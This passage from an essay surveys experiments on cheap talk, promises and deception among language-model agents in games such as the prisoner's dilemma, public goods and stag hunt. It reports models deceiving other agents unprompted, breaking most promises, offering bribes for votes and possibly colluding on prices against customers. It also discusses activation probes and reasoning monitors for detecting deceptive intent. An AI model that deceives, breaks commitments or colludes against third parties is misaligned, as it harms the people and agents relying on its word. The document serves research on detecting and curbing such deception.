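Casey and colleagues found that the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs without being instructed to. Their definition of deception is broad and includes saying nothing. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. Grok mostly withheld what it knew, but the two Claude models usually proposed the dangerous room to another agent.

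The other agents didn't know that anyone was informed. When everyone learned from the instructions that one agent was informed, deception collapsed in six of the eight models. McDaniel's uninformed players always knew that their partner had better information, which may be another reason lying gained the informed players so little.

Distrust had a cost too. Agents that challenged an honest warning entered the dangerous room twice as often as those that didn't.

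### Agents told to deceive

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026), Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Rajarshi Das and Parijat Dube gave copies of one model, Gemma-3-12B, different instructions. Neutral agents were given no special character. Benevolent agents were told to care about the other player's payoff as much as their own and not to wish to deceive. Deceptive agents were told they were self-interested and "may consider how to mislead or deceive". Because this prompt at least invited deception, the experiment shows what deception does in a game, but not how often models choose it on their own.

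Pairs of agents played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and its partner got nothing. In each round, a program reversed each agent's choice with 10% probability, so a partner couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

The researchers measured how much a message helped predict the sender's next action. If both actions are equally likely, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. A message that is always right removes that bit. One that is right 89% of the time removes about half a bit, and one that is right 58% of the time removes about 0.02 bits.

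Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried 0.50 and 0.49 bits of information about the sender's actions, while those from deceptive agents carried 0.02. Part of the gap arises because deceptive agents defected most of the time, so their actions were easier to predict even without messages. They broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones.

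Messages can be honest and still tell a partner nothing new, as when an agent always does the same thing and says so. But an agent that always does the opposite of what it says is perfectly informative to a partner who knows its habit. Similarly, Sobel proves that whenever messages affect the listener's choice in an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game with a common language, a dishonest sender could produce the same outcome, provided the listener knows how to interpret the lies.

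Honest agents benefited from being able to explain accidents. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Deceivers could also claim that their deliberate defections were accidents. People do this too. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of the board game Diplomacy, gives the example of a player who breaks a commitment and then claims to have typed the order wrong.

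The timing of the messages complicates these results. Agents wrote each message after choosing their action, and partners read it before the next round. But the prompt told agents that messages came before both players chose. A message could therefore be an account of the last action, a promise about the next one, or both.

### Why deceivers lose in one game and gain in another

The researchers used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread in a large population. In their model, a type grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. These published payoffs per round fit the results with messages:

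| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

When agents can send messages, deceivers earn less than neutral or benevolent agents against every type of opponent. In a population with equal shares of each type, deceivers average 1.59, compared with 1.91 for neutral and 1.97 for benevolent agents, and are projected to eventually disappear. Without messages they usually lost as well, but in 26% of the calculations on resampled data they could persist once they were common. These projections are based on 15 games per pairing, and no population of agents was evolved to test them.

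Deceivers did far better in a public goods game with four players. In each round, every agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. The harvesters shared that round's apples, while the cleaners got nothing. Too much waste reduced the crop. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners could stop it from growing.

| One deceiver among three | Deceiver's payoff per round, silence → messages | Each other agent's payoff, silence → messages | Group total, silence → messages |
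|---|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent agents** | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 | 10.18 → 11.27 |
| **Neutral agents** | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 | 10.01 → 11.50 |

Deceivers had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more when they could talk (71–78% of rounds, up from 62–63%), which left more of the crop to the deceiver. The group's total payoff also rose, so the messages would have looked successful in a study that measured only the total.

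The games differ in what a cheated player can do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deceiver that betrays a cooperating partner gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner then defects in every later round, the deceiver gets at most 1 point per round, 2 less than from continued cooperation. The instructions gave a 70% chance of another round after each one, or about 2.3 further rounds on average. The deceiver therefore loses about 4.7 points in later rounds, more than twice what it gained from the betrayal.

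In the public goods game, agents can't withhold cooperation from just one player. If they stop cleaning to punish the deceiver, the crop shrinks for all four, and if they keep cleaning, the deceiver still shares in the harvest. Knowing who lied therefore doesn't help the others, and a bad reputation does the deceiver little harm.

Players in the four-player stag hunt also cannot punish one hunter without punishing the others. But they gain nothing by falsely announcing "stag", so deceit is less tempting than in the public goods game. The risk of deceit would be greater in a stag hunt with several players and Aumann's incentives.

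### Looking for intent inside the model

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also looked for signs of deceptive intent in Gemma's internal activations. They recorded the activations at layer 32 of 48 as the model stated its action. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish rounds in which a deceiver promised cooperation but meant to defect from rounds in which it meant to cooperate but the program reversed its choice.

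Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.00. A classifier that used facts from the prompt, such as the history of play, scored 0.76, and one that used the text of the message scored 0.65. A classifier that used the words in the model's private reasoning scored 0.50.

The probe's perfect score may not show that it detects deceit. The probe read the activations just as the model was stating "Cooperate" or "Defect", and these differ depending on which word is coming. Every round in the comparison included a promise to cooperate, so a probe that detected only the coming "Defect" would get a perfect score. A fairer test would include rounds in which the agent openly announced that it would defect and then did. The estimate is also fragile because only 25 of the 1,261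 rounds involved an intention to cooperate.

Testing a probe outside its training setting gives stronger evidence. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on short factual statements that a model made while pretending to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on ten sets of richer scenarios. *AgentDecept* (2026) notes that such detectors' performance varies with the setting and the type of lie, and cites critiques that caution against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

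*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that current models reliably put their intent into words when they deceive strategically, so a monitor could catch them by reading their reasoning. A classifier that looked only at single words and pairs of words found no such warning in Gemma's private reasoning, where it scored 0.50. A monitor that understood whole sentences might have done better.

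## Arrangements that make messages more reliable

Reading a model's activations is one way to check whether it means what it announces. Another is to change the setting, for instance by giving listeners a record of the speaker's past conduct, punishing broken promises or making announcements binding. Under some of these arrangements, messages are still cheap talk. Others change the payoffs or available actions, and so work for a different reason.

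Agents sometimes keep their word without such arrangements. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models and people play a game of conquest in which they made private deals that the rules didn't enforce. The models kept 70% of their agreements and people kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers told agents to deceive where necessary, the agents' share of wins rose from 22% to 33%.

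### A record of past conduct

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared messages with a record of players' past actions. In their stag hunt, players get 70 each if both choose the risky action, a player who chooses it alone gets 10, and a player who chooses the safe action gets 55 whatever the partner does. The risky action is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 75% likely to choose it too. Students played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced an intended action. In others, one player saw what the partner had done in the previous round.

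For *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) ran sessions in which the receiver saw both the sender's current message and the sender's previous action. In some of these, the receiver also saw the sender's previous message, and so could tell whether the sender had lied. The last column is calculated from the published rates of risky choices and matching choices.

| What the receiver saw | Players who took the risk | Pairs in which both took it |
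|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 61% | 36% |
| **Sender's last action** | 76% | 59% |
| **Sender's message** | 84% | 76% |
| **Message and last action** | 78% | 68% |
| **Message, last action and last message** | 82% | 76% |

(The 61% and 84% given earlier for this experiment count individual players, not pairs.)

In the stag hunt, messages matched the sender's choice more often than the sender's last action did (89% versus 80%). In the prisoner's dilemma, the last action matched more often (72% versus 63%). This fits the theory of credible messages, because a player who plans to play safe in this stag hunt gains nothing from lying, while a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains from it.

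Adding a record of the sender's past play to a message brought no significant improvement over the message alone. Pairs did at least as well as with one signal when the message and the record agreed, but about as badly as pairs with no information when they conflicted. A conflict arose, for example, when someone who had just played safe announced the risky action.

A sender's record of lying helped predict whether they would keep a promise, but receivers made little use of it. In the stag hunt, 374 of the 377 senders who promised the risky action after keeping the same promise in the previous round kept it again. Of the 18 who repeated the promise after breaking it, only 1 kept it, yet 8 of the 18 receivers took the risk. Duffy and Feltovich suggest that most senders stayed honest because they knew their next partner could find out about a lie, and that receivers therefore had less need to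 check.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where lying is more tempting, the share of truthful messages rose from 56% to 64% when lies were visible. A record works this way only while the sender has a future partner who will see it. When senders who had just kept a promise to cooperate made the same promise again, they kept it 85% of the time in rounds three to nine, but 70% of the time in the last round.

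The closest evidence for language models comes from a much harsher game. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, 20 copies of GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, could attack their neighbours, and all lost if they exhausted a shared biosphere. When agents that could see their neighbours' resources could also declare whom they would attack next, the share of runs ending in collapse fell from 40% to 7%. But the groups that lasted to the end had fewer members left. Attacks rose slightly, and the average agent's chance of surviving fell from 65% to 35%.

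In some runs, agents also saw how well each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. The collapse rate fell from 13% to 0%, although agents made false declarations about as often as before. If the record helped, it probably did so by showing listeners whom to believe, whereas the record in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with students seems to have mainly affected the speakers. But the evidence is thin. The percentages are consistent with four collapses in 30 runs without the record and none in 30 with it, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

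When the shared biosphere started out large, agents that could see how much was left preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents that couldn't. Agents that could see the level may have consumed more because they knew there was plenty. According to the paper's abstract, this information reduced depletion, but the detailed results indicate the opposite. The rate of false declarations stayed at 65–70% when agents had the information, though they made more empty threats and fewer attacks on a target other than the one they had announced.

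### Someone to punish broken promises

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added institutions one at a time to a public goods game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and the multiplier is 1.6, as in Madmoun and Lahlou's first version, but with five agents instead of four. An agent earns 13.6 tokens more by keeping all its tokens than by contributing them, so a promise to contribute fails Farrell's test here too.

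Public messages still raised average cooperation across six models, from 59% with no communication to 92%. This measure is lenient because it counts any contribution above zero as cooperation. Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time without messages, yet their average contribution doubled from 10 tokens to 20 when they could send public messages.

When agents could send only private messages, cooperation averaged 70%, but in Gemini groups it was 32%, compared with 56% without messages. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. Another possible reason, based on Chwe's theory, is that an agent that receives a private assurance doesn't know what the others have heard.

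The researchers then made one agent a manager, which sees every contribution and can spend up to ten tokens on punishment. Each token takes three from the target. Spending five on an agent that contributed nothing takes 15 from it, more than the 13.6 it gained by free-riding. An agent that expects this does better by contributing, so its promise to contribute becomes believable. The budget is enough to punish two complete free-riders this much, but not four. Messages still cost nothing, but the threat of punishment changes the payoffs of the game that follows.

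Messages may account for most of the gains in cooperation that the study found in groups with a manager who could punish agents. Grok cooperated 16% of the time in groups with no manager and no messages, and 100% of the time in groups with both. In separate runs without a manager, talk alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen cooperated 56–76% of the time in groups with both a manager and messages, and 62% of the time with talk alone.

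Groups that mixed five of the six models give a fairer comparison because they could talk both with and without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen, but hardly changed it in the one mix that didn't. Wherever Qwen and Grok were both present, their contributions declined towards zero by the last round. However, a group of one Qwen agent and four Claude agents cooperated 99.5% of the time without any enforcement.

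Punishment changed Qwen's contributions more than its promises. For 13–33% of the messages that included a promise, Qwen still contributed much less than it had promised.

Agents also competed for the manager's job by offering private deals, such as a reward in exchange for a vote. Two of the six models did this when the job was unpaid, and five did when it carried a salary of five tokens a round. Agents honoured only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward, far below the rate in the conquest game. Elections did little to discipline managers. Single-model groups never replaced the first manager they elected, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections.

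Oversight of the punishments also seemed to matter. When every agent could see whom the manager had punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok made no false promises. When the target didn't learn who had punished it, their rates of false promises rose to 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%. These changes are small and come from five runs per condition, with no margins of error. Qwen's rate was about 21% in both conditions.

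### When an announcement becomes a commitment

In the weakest-link game of Shi and colleagues, five agents announce their efforts one after another and then choose in private. If the announcements were binding, the last agent would see four fixed efforts and do best to match the lowest. The fourth agent, knowing this, would do best to match the lowest of the first three. By the same reasoning, the first agent could safely commit to an effort of 5, because every later agent would gain by matching it. If all five reason this way, the efficient equilibrium is the only outcome.

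The payoffs for the final efforts are the same as before, but the announcement is no longer cheap talk. It is itself the sender's move, so listeners can't ignore it as they always can with cheap talk.

Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested a more gradual version on people. Players in a minimum-effort game committed to their words step by step as they communicated. Theory again predicts only the efficient outcome. In the laboratory, this arrangement raised payoffs significantly and produced more efficient results than several forms of non-binding communication.

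Players can commit gradually by posting choices that take effect at a deadline and can be revised only at random moments before then. Suppose two hunters in the stag hunt with hare at 8 have both posted "hare", and the first to get a chance to revise switches to "stag". If the partner gets no chance to follow, the hunter who switched ends up with nothing. But the switch is worth the risk if the partner would follow at the next opportunity and is more than 80% likely to get one in time. That condition is easy to meet early on. As the deadline approaches, a posted choice becomes harder to change and therefore better evidence of what the player will do.

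Gradual commitment favors one player over another when they disagree about which equilibrium is best, as in the battle of the sexes. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues show that revisable plans still generally lead to a single outcome in such games. That outcome depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets to revise, so whoever designs the timing may also be deciding whose preferred equilibrium is played.

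Binding announcements are fairly easy to arrange in software, since the program that runs the game can submit the announced choice itself. They are much harder to arrange when an agent acts outside the program's control, for instance by sending an email or placing an order elsewhere.

An oath is a weaker form of commitment, and messages sent under it are still cheap talk. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary promise to tell the truth before they exchanged messages in a coordination game. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent. Senders were more truthful, and receivers trusted them more. Since the oath did not change the payoffs, it presumably worked through people's reluctance to lie. A developer could put similar words in a model's prompt, but the model might treat them as another instruction, and its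 partners would need to know that the prompt contained them.

### Contracts, mediators and repetition

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements using the same models and games. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played four games in which each player can gain at the others' expense. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

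A contract in this game might require a lone defector to transfer 2 to the partner. The defector would then keep 1 instead of 3, and the partner would get 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would earn more whatever the other player does. A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone, so that nobody can exploit a player who delegates. In the experiment, the models proposed contracts and mediators and voted on them.

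The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7% |
| **New partners, with a detailed record of past play** | 23% |
| **New partners, with a simple record** | 32% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 70% |
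| **Contract** | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that nearly all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among rational players if the game is likely enough to continue. The differences therefore come from how the models used the arrangements.

Records of past conduct were the least effective arrangement. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Extra information about whom a partner had played and how those players had behaved didn't help and may have made things worse. When the same agents play repeatedly, an agent can withhold cooperation from a partner that cheated it, which is simpler than judging a stranger from a summary.

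The proof does not rule out bad equilibria. If everyone expects everyone else to reject the contract and defect, nobody gains by behaving differently. But in a simulated population where higher-earning models gradually replaced the others, repetition, mediators and contracts each led to at least 99% of the possible gain. Without any arrangement, the same process reduced the gain from 7% to 2%. *CoopEval* did not test plain talk, so its results can't show how much a contract adds to a message.

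The arrangements ranked differently in its stag hunt, which served as a check. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose stag without help. Every arrangement except contracts solved the problem for all the models, while contracts failed for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. A player who trusts its partner to hunt stag already wants to do the same, so a payment scheme mostly adds complexity.

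A mediator suits the stag hunt particularly well. In the four-player game with payoffs of 10, 3 and 0, suppose that a mediator hunts stag for the players if all four delegate, and otherwise hunts hare for those who do. A player who delegates gets either 10 or 3, which is at least as good as hunting hare, whatever the others do. All four could still hunt hare without delegating. Messages can only reduce players' uncertainty about what the others will do, whereas this mediator ensures that a player who delegates cannot lose by misjudging them.

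### Agreeing on what an announcement means

Agents may break some promises because they interpret the same words differently, as perhaps happened between Llama and GPT in the Diner's Dilemma. Developers could give every agent in a mixed group the same short definition of an announcement. In a weakest-link game, it might read: "Announcing a number means you will choose it unless another player announces a lower one, in which case you will choose the lowest number announced."

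Such a rule would leave messages non-binding, but it would distinguish sensible adjustment from a broken promise. An agent that announces 5, hears a 2 and chooses 2 would have kept its word. The rule would also prevent the mismatch that occurs when three agents announce 5, 5 and 2, and then the first two switch to 2 while the third switches to 5. All three would choose 2, but they would still need another round of messages to reach the efficient equilibrium, in which they all choose 5.

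This idea remains a proposal. Duffy and Feltovich told senders that a message should indicate the action they intended to take, but didn't bind them to it. But every sender received that explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment what difference it made. The closest precedent with language models is the shared text that Hayler and colleagues added to agents' prompts, which covered how to act, not how to interpret a message.

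A proper test would run the same mixed groups with and without the definition and change nothing else in the prompts. I expect the definition to help in the weakest-link game, where an agent wants to keep its promise if the others believe it. It should help much less in the Diner's Dilemma, because an agent that understands its promise still gains by breaking it.

### Who pays when agents coordinate

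Sellers also have Pareto-ranked equilibria. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns 15 that week and the other earns nothing. After any week in which someone undercuts, both charge the low price from then on. If there is always a 90% chance of another week, their expected total earnings are as follows, with the first seller's listed first.

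| | Second seller starts high | Second seller starts low |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller starts high** | 100, 100 | 54, 69 |
| **First seller starts low** | 69, 54 | 60, 60 |

This is a stag hunt. Both prices are stable, and both sellers prefer the high one. Starting high is worthwhile if the other seller is more than about 16% likely to do the same, so even a fairly unreliable message could justify it. Aumann's objection applies here, as it did to Farrell and Rabin's price-fixing firms, because a successful lie earns 69 instead of 60, but it matters less when the threshold is so low.

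Talk does seem to help human sellers collude, as in the laboratory markets that Holt surveys (cited in Duffy and Feltovich). *CoopEval* warns of the same risk for language models, since agents can cooperate in ways that harm everyone else.

The arrangements in this section would help sellers keep prices high as much as they help hunters cooperate. A public record of prices exposes anyone who undercuts, and a contract could make the undercutter pay compensation. Two sellers that hand their pricing to the same program are in effect using a mediator. None of the language-model games described so far includes a customer, so a higher total payoff for the agents has counted as an improvement. An experiment on sellers would also have to report what the buyers paid.
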